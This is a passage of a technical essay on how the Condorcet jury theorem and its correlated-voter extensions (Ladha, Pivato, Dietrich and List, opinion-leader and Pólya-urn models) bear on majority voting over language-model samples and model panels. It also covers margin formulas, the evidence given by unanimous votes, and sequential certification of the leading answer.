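M(n, p) − ρ n(n − 1)(p − ½) C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2).

If *p* is above one half, a positive correlation always lowers accuracy, to 0.788 in the example. Adding jurors can also lower accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which adding more helps again. The assumption limits the correlation to at most 2/(n − 1), because above that the formula gives some patterns of votes a negative probability.

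The second theorem instead takes the distribution closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences between the probabilities of the voting patterns. Correlation then has no effect on the majority's accuracy, which is 0.844, as in Condorcet's formula. It makes unanimous correct votes more likely and narrow correct majorities less likely, by amounts that cancel. The range of correlations the theorem allows shrinks quickly as the jury grows, again because no probability can be negative. At *p* = 0.7 the correlation can be at most 0.06 for 11 jurors and about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 101.

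If the question is fixed, samples are uncorrelated, so both theorems reduce to Condorcet's formula with *θ* in place of *p*. If the question is drawn at random, the theorems' assumptions can still hold for three samples. For example, the first set above satisfies the first theorem at *n* = 3, and the theorem's formula gives the set's majority accuracy of 0.757. For five or more samples, neither theorem's assumptions can hold if *θ* varies. The first theorem requires the correlation among any four votes to be zero, but for samples this correlation is proportional to the average of (θ − s)⁴, which is positive whenever *θ* varies. A similar argument rules out the second theorem's assumptions.

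So the invariance theorem is no reason for confidence in a majority vote over samples. It is useful because it proves that pairwise correlation alone cannot determine how much accuracy a jury loses. Correlation can still leave the limit unchanged for a different reason, as on the first set, where *θ* varies but stays above one half.

### How much correlation a majority can tolerate

Although *ρ* does not fix the limiting accuracy, it does bound it. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can fall a given distance below its mean. Applied to *θ* with *s* above one half, it gives

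limiting accuracy ≥ (s − ½)² / [(s − ½)² + ρs(1 − s)].

For *s* = 0.70 and *ρ* = 0.107, the limit is at least 0.64. No higher guarantee is possible from these two numbers, because they also describe a case where the limit is 0.64, with *θ* just below one half on 36% of the questions and about 0.81 on the rest. The bound from average accuracy alone, 2*s* − 1, is only 0.40. With *s* still at 0.70, the new bound rises to 0.95 at *ρ* = 0.01 but falls to 0.32 at *ρ* = 0.4, where the older bound is better.

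Krishna Ladha published the best-known result of this type in 1992. According to Kaniovski, Ladha proved that the conclusions of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation between jurors stays below a certain bound, and that this bound is lower for larger juries.

One such bound follows from the inequality above. A very large vote is at least as accurate as a single sample if

ρ ≤ ((s − ½)/s)².

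For *s* = 0.70 the right-hand side is 0.082. Both sets of questions have a higher correlation than that, and a large vote still gains accuracy on both, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The right-hand side never exceeds one quarter, so a model with *ρ* = 0.4 does not meet the condition even at a very high accuracy.

When the question is fixed, samples meet any bound on positive correlation, so the only remaining condition is that *θ* exceeds one half. If the question is instead drawn at random, whether the samples meet a bound for a particular *n* depends on the model and the benchmark. But *ρ* does not change with *n*, so a bound that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows eventually fails unless *θ* is the same on every question.

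Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general theorem, of which he describes Ladha's result as a special case. It covers majority and plurality votes and several other rules. The probability that the group is right, or very nearly right when the answer is a quantity, tends to 1 if three conditions hold:

- Each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, this means being right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.
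- The average variance of a vote grows more slowly than the number of voters. Votes for one of a fixed list of answers always meet this.
- The average covariance between two voters tends to zero as the group grows.

The last condition allows strong correlation between some voters. Pivato's example is a social network in which people's errors are correlated only with those of their neighbours. If each of 10,000 voters has a correlation of 0.4 with 50 others and none with the rest, the average correlation is 0.002. The average falls further as the network grows, provided that the number of neighbours per person grows more slowly than the population.

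Samples on a fixed question have zero covariance, so Pivato's theorem requires only that the correct answer be the model's most probable one, as in List and Goodin's theorem. When the question is random, every sample is in effect a neighbour of every other, because they all face the same question. The average covariance is then Var(*θ*), regardless of the number of samples. On the first set above it stays at 0.0225, so the theorem's covariance condition fails.

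The vote on that set still converges to the correct answer every time, so the covariance does not have to vanish. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir (2008) define a sequence of votes as satisfying the theorem if the probability of a correct majority tends to 1, and this definition does not mention correlation. For samples on random questions, that happens exactly when *θ* is above one half on practically every question.

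### Votes drawn from an urn

In 1993 Berg modelled dependent jurors as draws from an urn of "right" and "wrong" balls. Pivato reports the results for two versions. In the first, jurors don't put their balls back, so each right vote makes the next one slightly less likely to be right, and Condorcet's limit still holds. In the second, the Pólya urn, each juror returns the ball and adds another of the same kind, so each vote makes the next one more likely to match it. The majority of a large jury is then more reliable than one juror but doesn't become certain to be right.

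Suppose a Pólya urn starts with seven right balls and three wrong ones. Each juror draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another of the same kind. Every juror is right with probability 0.7, and any two votes have a correlation of 1/11, or about 0.09. As the jury grows, the share of right balls settles at a value that depends on the early draws. The majority's limiting accuracy is the probability that this value is above one half, which is 466/512 ≈ 0.91.

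For a fixed question, samples behave like draws from an urn in which each ball is put back and none is added. Drawing without replacement cannot model them, because it makes votes negatively correlated and a common *θ* never does. When the question is random, the Pólya urn can fit them exactly. If it starts with seven balls of one color and three of the other, it gives every sequence of votes the same probability as a benchmark on which *θ* follows the beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3. Bay and Yearick give the correlation for a beta distribution with parameters α and β as 1/(α + β + 1), which is again 1/11 here.

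Data from one session per question therefore cannot distinguish samples that influence each other from independent samples on questions of varying difficulty. A second session on the same questions could, because the questions would be as difficult as before, but the influence between samples would start afresh and could lead to a different share of right answers on a question.

Ladha's 1993 work covers exchangeable votes in general, including those drawn from a Pólya urn. He interpreted the hidden probability behind such votes as a source of information that the jurors share. Samples from one language model are exchangeable whether the question is fixed or random, so they always fit his setting. When the question is random, the shared source is the question.

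### Nine different models

The effective number of votes has become a common measure for panels of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more similar models could raise this number to at most about 2.6.

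The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

| Items | Effective votes of nine | Panel accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
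| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel was most accurate on the tasks where it had the fewest effective votes, so one cannot infer accuracy from the effective number of votes alone. This doesn't mean that correlation helps, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Comparing a vote of different models with the best of them is also a stricter test than comparing a vote of samples with a single sample. On MNLI the nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5%, and the vote beat that average by 4.5 points. It gained almost nothing over the best model because the votes of weaker and stronger models counted equally. Samples from one model all have the same accuracy on a question, so there is no more accurate voter to compare the vote with.

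If one model usually gets a question wrong, more samples from it won't fix the error, but a panel of different models could outvote it. Kohli's data suggest that the nine models seldom correct each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers.

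Kohli argues that shared difficulty explains little of the 22-point shortfall. He grouped the items into three levels by how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulated judges that were independent within each level. They reached about 94%, and he attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to difficulty. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. An item on which people agree may mislead all nine models, and the simulation counts this as dependence between judges. The judges ran separately at temperature zero, so their answers to any given item have hardly any randomness that could be correlated. Instead, the nine models tend to fail on the same items.

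Voting can still help when the effective number is two. The small Llama model's samples had nearly the same correlation, yet their plurality vote raised accuracy by 18 points. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between his judges would raise the effective number from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the accuracy gap. The increase in effective number follows from the formula, but the accuracy gain would depend on whether the judges stopped making the same errors on items where the majority was wrong.

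## Shared evidence and opinion leaders

The accuracy of a large majority vote depends on how the votes come to be correlated, as well as on the pairwise correlation itself. Jurors may all look at the same evidence, or each may sometimes copy a leader. Samples from one language model can resemble either kind of juror, depending on the input the developer gives the model.

### Jurors who see the same evidence

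Suppose the wind blows an innocent man's hair to a crime scene, and nobody can explain how it got there unless he was present. One juror would convict him, and so would a thousand. Dietrich and List (2004) use this case against Condorcet's theorem in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. A larger jury would have more information if each juror found a separate clue at the scene. But jurors in a courtroom all hear the same testimony, so adding jurors adds no evidence.

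They describe the two situations with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In Condorcet's model, an arrow runs from the truth (guilty or innocent) to each vote. In theirs, an arrow runs from the truth to the body of evidence, and others run from the evidence to each vote. Votes are independent once their latest common cause is fixed. In their model that cause is the evidence, as it was for the jurors who all heard the same witness, so the votes need not be independent when only the truth is fixed.

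Dietrich and List distinguish the correct vote, which matches the truth, from the *ideal vote*. An observer who interpreted the evidence as well as possible, without knowing the truth, would cast the ideal vote. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to cast it, whatever the evidence. The probability might be 0.95 when the evidence is clear and 0.55 when it is confusing. Then, as the jury grows,

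1. the probability that the majority casts the ideal vote tends to 1;
2. the probability that the majority is correct tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of trials, and each juror casts the ideal vote with probability 0.8. One juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A jury of eleven is right 89.1% of the time, and no jury, however large, can exceed 90%. Condorcet's formula would give 98.8% for eleven jurors who are each right with probability 0.8, and would approach 100% as the jury grew.

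A juror's accuracy *θ* is 0.8 on trials with sound evidence and 0.2 on trials with misleading evidence, so the limit is again the share of cases with *θ* above one half. The model assumes that jurors tend to read every body of evidence well, so *θ* falls below one half, and a large jury goes wrong, only in cases where the best possible reader would go wrong too.

### Jurors who copy a leader

The other model comes from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989). A leader reaches one verdict, which is right with probability *p*. Each juror independently copies that verdict with probability π and otherwise judges alone, also with accuracy *p*. Copying doesn't change a juror's individual accuracy, which is πp + (1 − π)p = *p*.

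Once the leader's verdict is fixed, the votes are independent. A juror is then right with probability

- π + (1 − π)p if the leader is right;
- (1 − π)p if the leader is wrong.

Let *p* be above one half. The probability for a leader who is right is then above one half too, so a large majority is right whenever the leader is. If the leader is wrong, a large majority is still right as long as (1 − π)p > ½, which rearranges to

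π < 1 − 1/(2p).

As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 below this threshold, because the majority is almost always right even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority almost always agrees with the leader, so its accuracy tends to *p*, the same as one juror's. At the threshold, each juror is equally likely to be right or wrong when the leader is wrong, so the majority's accuracy tends to (1 + *p*)/2.

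At *p* = 0.6 the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2 = 1/6, so the guarantee fails if each juror copies the leader one time in five. The table shows how slowly the effect appears.

| Copying probability π | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.743 | 0.915 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.641 | 0.60 |

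With π = 0.2, each juror has an accuracy of 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.48 when the leader is wrong. Because this mixes an easy case with a hard one, the majority's accuracy rises at first, peaks at about 0.75 with 37 jurors, and then falls back toward 0.60 as more jurors are added.

The correlation behind this is tiny. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the leader's influence into standard measures of dependence. A juror's expected vote differs by exactly π between a leader who is right and one who is wrong, so the covariance of two votes is π² times the variance of the leader's verdict, p(1 − p). Dividing by the variance of a vote, which is also p(1 − p), gives

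ρ = π².

Two jurors are linked through the leader only if both copy, so the correlation between their votes is π². At *p* = 0.6, the threshold of π = 1/6 corresponds to a correlation of 1/36, or about 0.028. At *p* = 0.51, the threshold is 0.0196 and the correlation is about 0.0004. Even at *p* = 0.9, a correlation above 0.2 makes the majority no better than a single juror.

This threshold matches the bound derived earlier from Cantelli's inequality, under which a very large vote is at least as accurate as one voter if *ρ* ≤ ((s − ½)/s)². With *s* = *p*, the right-hand side is the square of 1 − 1/(2p). For a very large vote, a leader whose influence is just past the threshold is therefore the worst source of that much correlation. In the last section, the two sets of questions with an average accuracy of 0.70 and *ρ* = 0.107 had limits of 1.00 and 0.80. Jurors of the same accuracy who copy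 a leader with probability 0.327 also have *ρ* = 0.107, but their limit is 0.70.

If *p* is below one half, copying helps. At *p* = 0.4, a large enough group of independent jurors almost always returns a wrong majority. Suppose instead that each juror copies a leader of the same accuracy with probability π. When the leader is right, each juror is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6π, which exceeds one half if π is above 1/6. A large majority is then almost always right when the leader is, so its limiting accuracy rises from 0 to 0.4, which is only the accuracy of a single juror.

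### Leaders who are better or worse than the voters

Karge reports that Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann allowed the leader's accuracy to differ from the voters' and identified the threshold at which the majority's guarantee breaks down. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability (1 − π)p, which does not depend on the leader's accuracy, *r*. The threshold for π therefore stays at 1 − 1/(2p), and above it the majority's accuracy tends to *r* as the number of voters grows.

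If voters with an accuracy of 0.6 copy a leader with an accuracy of 0.9 one time in five, each voter's accuracy rises to 0.66, but the majority's accuracy in the limit of many voters falls from 1 to 0.9. The same leader helps when voters have an accuracy of 0.4, raising the majority's limiting accuracy from 0 to 0.9.

*Are good leaders truly good? (2023)* finds that, paradoxically, the jury theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable. In the copying model, a good leader does harm only if voters copy him more because he is good. For example, voters with an accuracy of 0.6 might copy a leader with an accuracy of 0.9 with probability 0.2, but a leader with an accuracy of 0.6 with probability only 0.1. A large enough electorate is then right more often with the worse leader. With 101 voters, though, the majority is still right more often with the better leader, 93.4% of the time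 compared with 91.5%.

Karge and co-workers extended the model to questions with many answers, on which voters may approve several. Let Δ be the correct answer's smallest lead over any other answer in average probability of approval, when voters judge alone. A large vote finds the correct answer if π < Δ/(Δ + 1). When each voter names one answer and the leader picks the closest wrong one, copying adds π to that answer's share and reduces the correct answer's lead among independent votes to Δ(1 − π). The correct answer therefore stays ahead only if Δ(1 − π) > π. With two answers, Δ is 2p − 1, so the limit on π is again 1 − 1/(2p).

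With *k* answers and *n* voters, the probability of a correct result is at least

1 − (k − 1)[r·exp(−nΔ²(1 − π)²/2) + (1 − r)·exp(−n(Δ(1 − π) − π)²/2)].

Karge's example has 100 voters, five answers, Δ = 0.3, π = 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time. The bound guarantees only a 0.48 probability that the plurality is right, but with 500 voters it guarantees more than 0.99. Like the other exponential bounds, it is loose. If each voter names one answer, choosing the correct one with probability 0.44 and each wrong one with probability 0.14, a plurality of 100 voters with this leader is right about 99% of the time.

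### How the two models differ

Dietrich and List distinguish their model from those with opinion leaders by the arrows in the models' diagrams. In the opinion-leader models, a separate arrow runs from the truth to each vote, so jurors who copy a leader still have their own access to the truth, while jurors who share all their evidence do not. Dietrich and List add that the older models usually change the speed of convergence but not the limit, provided that the votes are not too highly correlated. At *p* = 0.6, even a correlation of 0.028 is too high.

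A juror who casts the ideal vote with probability 0.8 behaves like one who copies that vote with probability 0.6 and tosses a fair coin otherwise, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Shared evidence therefore acts like a leader whose followers have a private accuracy of one half. Putting *p* = ½ into the threshold gives 0, so any influence is enough for the evidence to decide the outcome. This is why a jury with shared evidence can never do better than that evidence, while a jury with a leader can do better than its leader if its members vote independently often enough.

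### Can voters defer and stay independent?

Owen subtitled an earlier theorem on leaders "Think for Yourself, John". The philosopher David Estlund thought this advice unwarranted. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), he argued that deferring to a leader need not make votes dependent, and that it can make each voter, and so the group, more accurate.

Estlund measures deference by how often a voter agrees with the leader for any reason, not by π. A voter with an accuracy of 0.6 who never listens to a leader with an accuracy of 0.8 still agrees with him 56% of the time, since both are often right. In Estlund's main example, the leader has an accuracy of 0.8, and two voters each have an accuracy of 0.6 and agree with the leader 60% of the time.

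| | Both voters right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right (probability 0.8) | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong (probability 0.2) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability that both voters are right is 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which is 0.6², so they are independent of each other. When the leader is wrong, the two voters always vote alike, and when he is right, they disagree more often than they would by chance. These two dependencies happen to cancel. Estlund admits it is hard to imagine what would produce such a balance in a real vote.

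He therefore gives a second table, with the same three accuracies, in which he claims that the voters are independent when the leader is right, when he is wrong, and overall. The numbers do not quite bear this out. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so independence requires both to be right in 25% of those cases. In the table they are both right in 23.75%. No other numbers would fix this. If votes are independent given the leader's verdict, their overall covariance is

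r(1 − r) × (accuracy when the leader is right − accuracy when he is wrong)².

The two accuracies in the second table are 0.625 and 0.5, so the covariance would be 0.0025. The covariance is zero only if the leader is always right, the leader is always wrong, or the voters are equally accurate whether the leader is right or wrong.

The examples also don't extend to large groups, because the average correlation among *n* votes with equal variance is never below −1/(n − 1). In the first table, the correlation between the voters is −0.28 when the leader is right, which is possible for at most four voters. In the second, it is −0.05 when the leader is wrong, which is possible for at most 21. In a large group of similar voters, the negative correlations must shrink towards zero, while the positive covariance from the leader remains. Estlund has shown that a common influence need not make two votes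 dependent, but not that a large electorate can defer to a fallible leader and still satisfy Condorcet's independence assumption.

His other point holds up better. He calls deference "blind" if a voter's choice of when to agree with the leader has nothing to do with when the leader is right. A reader might follow the *New York Times* on seven votes out of ten, chosen no better than at random, and reject its advice on the other three. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, that reader is right only 58% of the time. A reader who can tell when the newspaper is likely to be wrong does better. In the copying model, voters with this ability copy wrong verdicts less often than right ones, and only the copying of wrong verdicts counts against the threshold. Suppose voters with an accuracy of 0.6 copy a leader half the time when he is right and a tenth of the time when he is wrong. They are then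 right with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.54, so the majority of a large group is right in both cases, even though the votes are correlated.

### The prompt as evidence

Samples drawn from one prompt have the structure of Dietrich and List's model. The prompt is the shared evidence, and the votes are exactly independent given the prompt. Dietrich and List's premise about competence is less certain to hold, because a language model may consistently misread a question. Its most probable answer then differs from the one an ideal reader would give, and a large vote converges to the misreading.

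A large vote can be wrong because the evidence is misleading or because the model misreads it, and the type of question affects which is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the total evidence in a trial may leave the verdict open, whereas logic settles whether a mathematical conjecture is true. An ideal reader would always solve a fully stated mathematics problem, so if a large vote gets one wrong, the model has misread it. On a forecast, even the best reading of the available information will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the information points to the right answer on 90% of a set of yes-or-no forecasts, and the model's modal answer agrees with the best reading on 95% of those forecasts and 95% of the rest. The limiting accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Reading the same information perfectly would raise accuracy only to 0.90, and any further gain would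 require better information.

Samples that use tools can gather their own evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, which is perhaps the only kind of case in which a very large group could be infallible. Suppose a model answers a question by running a random simulation that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If each sample runs its own simulation, *θ* is 0.7 and the vote converges to the right answer. If the developer instead runs the simulation once and pastes the result into the prompt, and the samples follow it, the vote is right 70% of the time no matter how many samples vote. Separate tool calls help only if they don't make the same errors, and samples that send similar queries to one search engine may read the same misleading page.

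### A hint in the prompt

Suppose a user adds "I think the answer is no" to a yes-or-no question whose right answer is "yes", and *θ* is 0.6 without the hint. If each sample adopts the hint with probability 0.2 and otherwise answers as before, *θ* drops to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a majority vote over many samples switches from right to wrong. The samples are still independent because they all receive the same prompt, so the hint changes only *θ*. In the leader model, the hint corresponds to a leader who is always wrong on this question, whose verdict doesn't vary and so creates no correlation.

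The hint becomes an opinion leader when its content varies between sessions. If a different user writes the hint in each session and is right 60% of the time, two samples in the same session are correlated given the question, with *ρ* = 0.2² = 0.04, and a vote over many samples is right in 60% of sessions. If the software instead gets a hint from a different user for every sample, the vote converges to the right answer, as it did when a service picked the model version separately for each sample.

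### One beginning, many continuations

When the model writes the beginning of a solution once and completes it many times, all the completions share that one random draw. Unlike a hint from the user, the model generates the beginning itself, and a new run would produce a different one.

Suppose the beginning is sound with probability 0.6, and a completion is right 90% of the time after a sound beginning and 15% of the time after a flawed one. One completion is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The majority of many fresh samples with this accuracy would almost certainly be right. If the completions all share one beginning, a large majority vote is right only about 60% of the time, because it is almost always right after a sound beginning and wrong after a flawed one. The shared beginning is therefore a true opinion leader. This example is Boland and colleagues' model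 with *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the correlation between completions is 0.75², or about 0.56.

A majority vote over completions that share a beginning still converges to the right answer if completions are usually right even after a flawed beginning. For example, completions might be right 64% of the time after a sound beginning and 54% after a flawed one, which would make π 0.1. In practice there are many possible beginnings, each with its own probability that a completion is right. On a yes-or-no question, the vote's accuracy converges to the probability that the model writes a beginning after which completions are right more than half the time.

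Using several beginnings recovers most of the accuracy lost when samples share one, but adding more completions of each does not. With eleven beginnings, each leading to either 90% or 15% accuracy, and a very large number of completions of each, the pooled vote is right when at least six beginnings are of the 90% kind. That happens 75.3% of the time, the same accuracy as a majority vote over eleven fresh samples. With 101 fresh samples, the vote would be right 97.9% of the time.

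### Samples that read each other's answers

When samples can see earlier answers, the effect on the vote depends on which answers they see. For example, a sample that judges a yes-or-no question alone might be correct with probability *θ* = 0.6, while each new sample adopts the answer it reads with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges alone.

| What each new sample reads | Probability that a very large vote is right |
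|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The answer just before it | 1 |
| One earlier answer, picked at random | 1 |
| The majority so far | 0.66 |
| The first answer | 0.60 |

Only the last row has an opinion leader in the strict sense. The first answer is drawn once, with accuracy *θ*, and every later sample may copy it.

If each sample reads only the answer before it, the correlation between two votes halves with each step between them. Distant votes are nearly independent, so the average covariance tends to zero, as Pivato's theorem requires. The vote still converges to the right answer, but it needs about three times as many samples as independent voting to reach the same precision. The vote also converges to the right answer if each sample reads a random earlier answer. Half of the new votes then match the current share of right answers on average, and the other half move that share towards 0.6,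 where it settles.

Following the majority so far is riskier, because a wrong lead can feed itself. A new sample is right with probability 0.8 when the majority is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. A right lead of one vote has a probability of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75 of never disappearing, and a wrong lead of one has a probability of (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.57. If samples judge alone whenever the vote is tied, the right side wins in the long run with probability

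0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.57) ≈ 0.66.

The threshold for this trap is again 1 − 1/(2θ), here 1/6, but the loss just above it is smaller than with a single leader. At π = 0.2, a majority vote over many samples is right 91% of the time, compared with 60% when all samples read the first answer.

These calculations assume that samples copy right and wrong answers equally often. Samples that read the reasoning as well as the verdict might recognize a sound argument, as Estlund's wise voter does. Suppose *θ* is 0.4 and each sample reads one random earlier answer, which it adopts half the time if that answer is right and never if it is wrong, and otherwise answers independently. The share of right votes then settles at 4/7, or 57%, so a large vote is right on a question that independent samples would get wrong. The encyclopedia similarly describes deliberation as making voters more alike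 but giving each of them more information. If the samples are instead more easily persuaded by wrong answers than by right ones, reading each other's work can turn a right majority into a wrong one.

As with the Pólya urn, a single run cannot show whether there was a leader, but repeating the whole procedure on the same question can. With 100 fresh samples at *θ* = 0.6, the share of correct votes typically varies by about five percentage points from run to run. With one shared beginning of the kind described above, the share is near 90% in some runs and near 15% in others.

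## What a unanimous or lopsided vote shows

Condorcet's formula gives the probability, before any votes are cast, that the majority will be correct. Someone who already has eight "yes" answers and six "no" answers wants to know how likely it is that "yes" is correct, and the count alone does not determine this when the answers are samples from one model.

### The margin formula

Suppose the votes are independent, each voter is right with a known probability *p* whichever answer is correct, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely to be correct beforehand. If "yes" is correct, the fourteen votes, in the order in which they came, have probability p⁸(1 − p)⁶. If "no" is correct, they have probability p⁶(1 − p)⁸. Dividing the first by the second leaves (p/(1 − p))², because six votes on each side cancel. In general, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

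1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

At *p* = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right with probability 1/(1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845. Sasahara and colleagues compare this with 0.938, the probability, before anyone sees the votes, that fourteen such voters reach the right verdict. So a narrow lead is a good reason to trust the majority less than usual.

The formula goes back to Condorcet. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, pointed out that it does not depend on the number of voters. He compared a jury that votes 12–0 with one that votes 507–493. The second majority is more likely to be right, because it leads by 14 votes and the first by only 12. At *p* = 0.6, the probability is 0.992 for the 12–0 majority and 0.997 for the 507–493 majority.

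List also added the prior probability, which is how likely the verdict was to be correct before the vote. If *p* is 0.6 and only one defendant in a thousand is guilty, a jury needs a margin of 29 votes to be 99% sure of guilt. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, while a jury of 600 could reach the same certainty with a vote of 315 to 285.

As List showed, the margin alone doesn't determine how likely the majority answer is to be correct if voters are better at recognizing one answer than the other. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time when "yes" is correct, and "no" only 60% of the time when "no" is correct. A "yes" vote is then 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely when "yes" is correct as when "no" is, but a "no" vote is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely when "no" is correct as when "yes" is. If both answers are equally likely before the vote, two votes to none for "yes" make "yes" 84% likely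 to be correct, while six votes to four, with the same margin, make it only 9% likely.

### When the accuracy is unknown

If *p* were 0.6, a jury of 1,000 would produce 507 or fewer correct votes only about twice in a billion trials. Such a close result suggests that *p* is nearer to one half, but the margin formula treats *p* as fixed, so it does not account for this evidence.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, used the vote to estimate the jurors' accuracy. They assumed that, before the vote, all accuracies between one half and 1 are equally likely. A 10–0 verdict is then right with probability 0.9995, while a 56–44 verdict is right with probability only 0.884, although its margin is two votes larger. The same calculation gives 0.9999 for List's jury of twelve and about 0.67 for his jury of a thousand.

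Romeijn and Atkinson's model suits samples better than List's does, because the share of samples that give an answer estimates how likely the language model is to give it. But they assume that every juror is more often right than wrong. For a language model, this means that *θ*, the probability that a sample is right, is above one half on the question at hand, which the votes cannot show. If *θ* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a unanimous vote of any size would be right with probability one half, since the language model would be as likely to be reliably wrong as reliably right.

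### Ten unanimous samples

What a unanimous vote shows therefore depends on how *θ* is distributed over the questions. On a yes-or-no question drawn at random, *n* samples are all right with a probability equal to the average of θⁿ, and all wrong with a probability equal to the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ. So

P(right, given *n* unanimous votes) = (average of θⁿ) / (average of θⁿ + average of (1 − θ)ⁿ).

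Suppose *θ*, the probability that a single sample is right, is 0.95 on 90% of the questions and 0.05 on the other 10%. Ten samples are unanimous on about 60% of each kind. Among 1,000 questions, about 539 get a unanimous right answer and 60 get a unanimous wrong one, so a unanimous vote is right with probability 0.90.

The average accuracy *s* on this set is 0.86. Putting this into the margin formula gives an error probability of (0.14/0.86)¹⁰, or about 1.3 in a hundred million, but the true figure is one in ten. The formula fails because it treats the tenth agreeing vote as new evidence about the correct answer. After the first few votes, further agreement only confirms that the model strongly favors one answer, not whether that answer is correct.

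The table gives the probability that a unanimous vote is right, which depends heavily on the questions the model usually gets wrong. In every row, *θ* is 0.95 on 90% of the questions, and a majority vote over very many samples is right 90% of the time.

| θ on the other 10% | 1 sample | 2 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
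| 0 | 0.855 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.409 |

If the model's answers vary from sample to sample on the questions it tends to get wrong, as in the first row, a unanimous vote is very strong evidence that the answer is correct, and unanimity among more samples is even stronger evidence. In the second row, two agreeing samples give nearly as much information as any larger number could.

In the last row, a unanimous vote eventually becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right as the number of samples grows. At *θ* = 0.95, fifty samples are unanimous only 8% of the time, because they usually include at least one wrong answer. On the questions where *θ* is 0, they are always unanimous. Most unanimous votes of fifty therefore come from questions the model always gets wrong, while the majority answer in a 49-to-1 vote would almost certainly be right.

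Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar result for panels that approve or reject proposals. If votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, near-total approval can indicate a shared error. The best rule may then accept a proposal that a large majority approves but reject one that everyone approves.

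A unanimous vote is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because ten samples hardly ever agree on a wrong answer when the errors are scattered. A unanimous wrong answer is a risk only on questions with one dominant wrong answer.

### Certifying the leading answer

Several recent methods attach a statistical guarantee to a vote and decide how many samples to draw. One is the Martingale Majority Certificate, from *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025).

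1. The software draws one more answer and updates three counts: the current leader, the runner-up, and all other answers together.
2. It compares the leader with the runner-up and, separately, with all the others combined. Each comparison has an evidence score, which rises when the leader gains a vote and falls when its rival does.
3. It stops once both scores are high enough, and otherwise draws again until the sampling budget runs out.

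The score divides the probability of the votes seen so far, averaged over the possible sizes of a genuine lead, by their probability if the two sides were equally likely. In a simple version, there are two answers, an earlier batch of samples has picked the candidate, and every size of lead gets equal weight. The score then starts at 1 and rises to 1.5 after one vote for the candidate, 2.33 after two, and 31.9 after seven unanimous votes.

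The score is never negative, and if the candidate has no genuine lead, it is not expected to rise at any step. Its probability of ever reaching 1/ε is therefore at most ε. With an accepted error rate ε of 5%, the threshold is 20, which seven unanimous votes are enough to reach. Because the guarantee covers the whole run, the software can check the score after every sample, which would inflate the error rate of an ordinary test. However, the candidate needs a larger lead. Under the approximate boundary in *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), it needs a lead of about 33 after 100 votes, compared with 18 for a test planned for exactly 100 votes.

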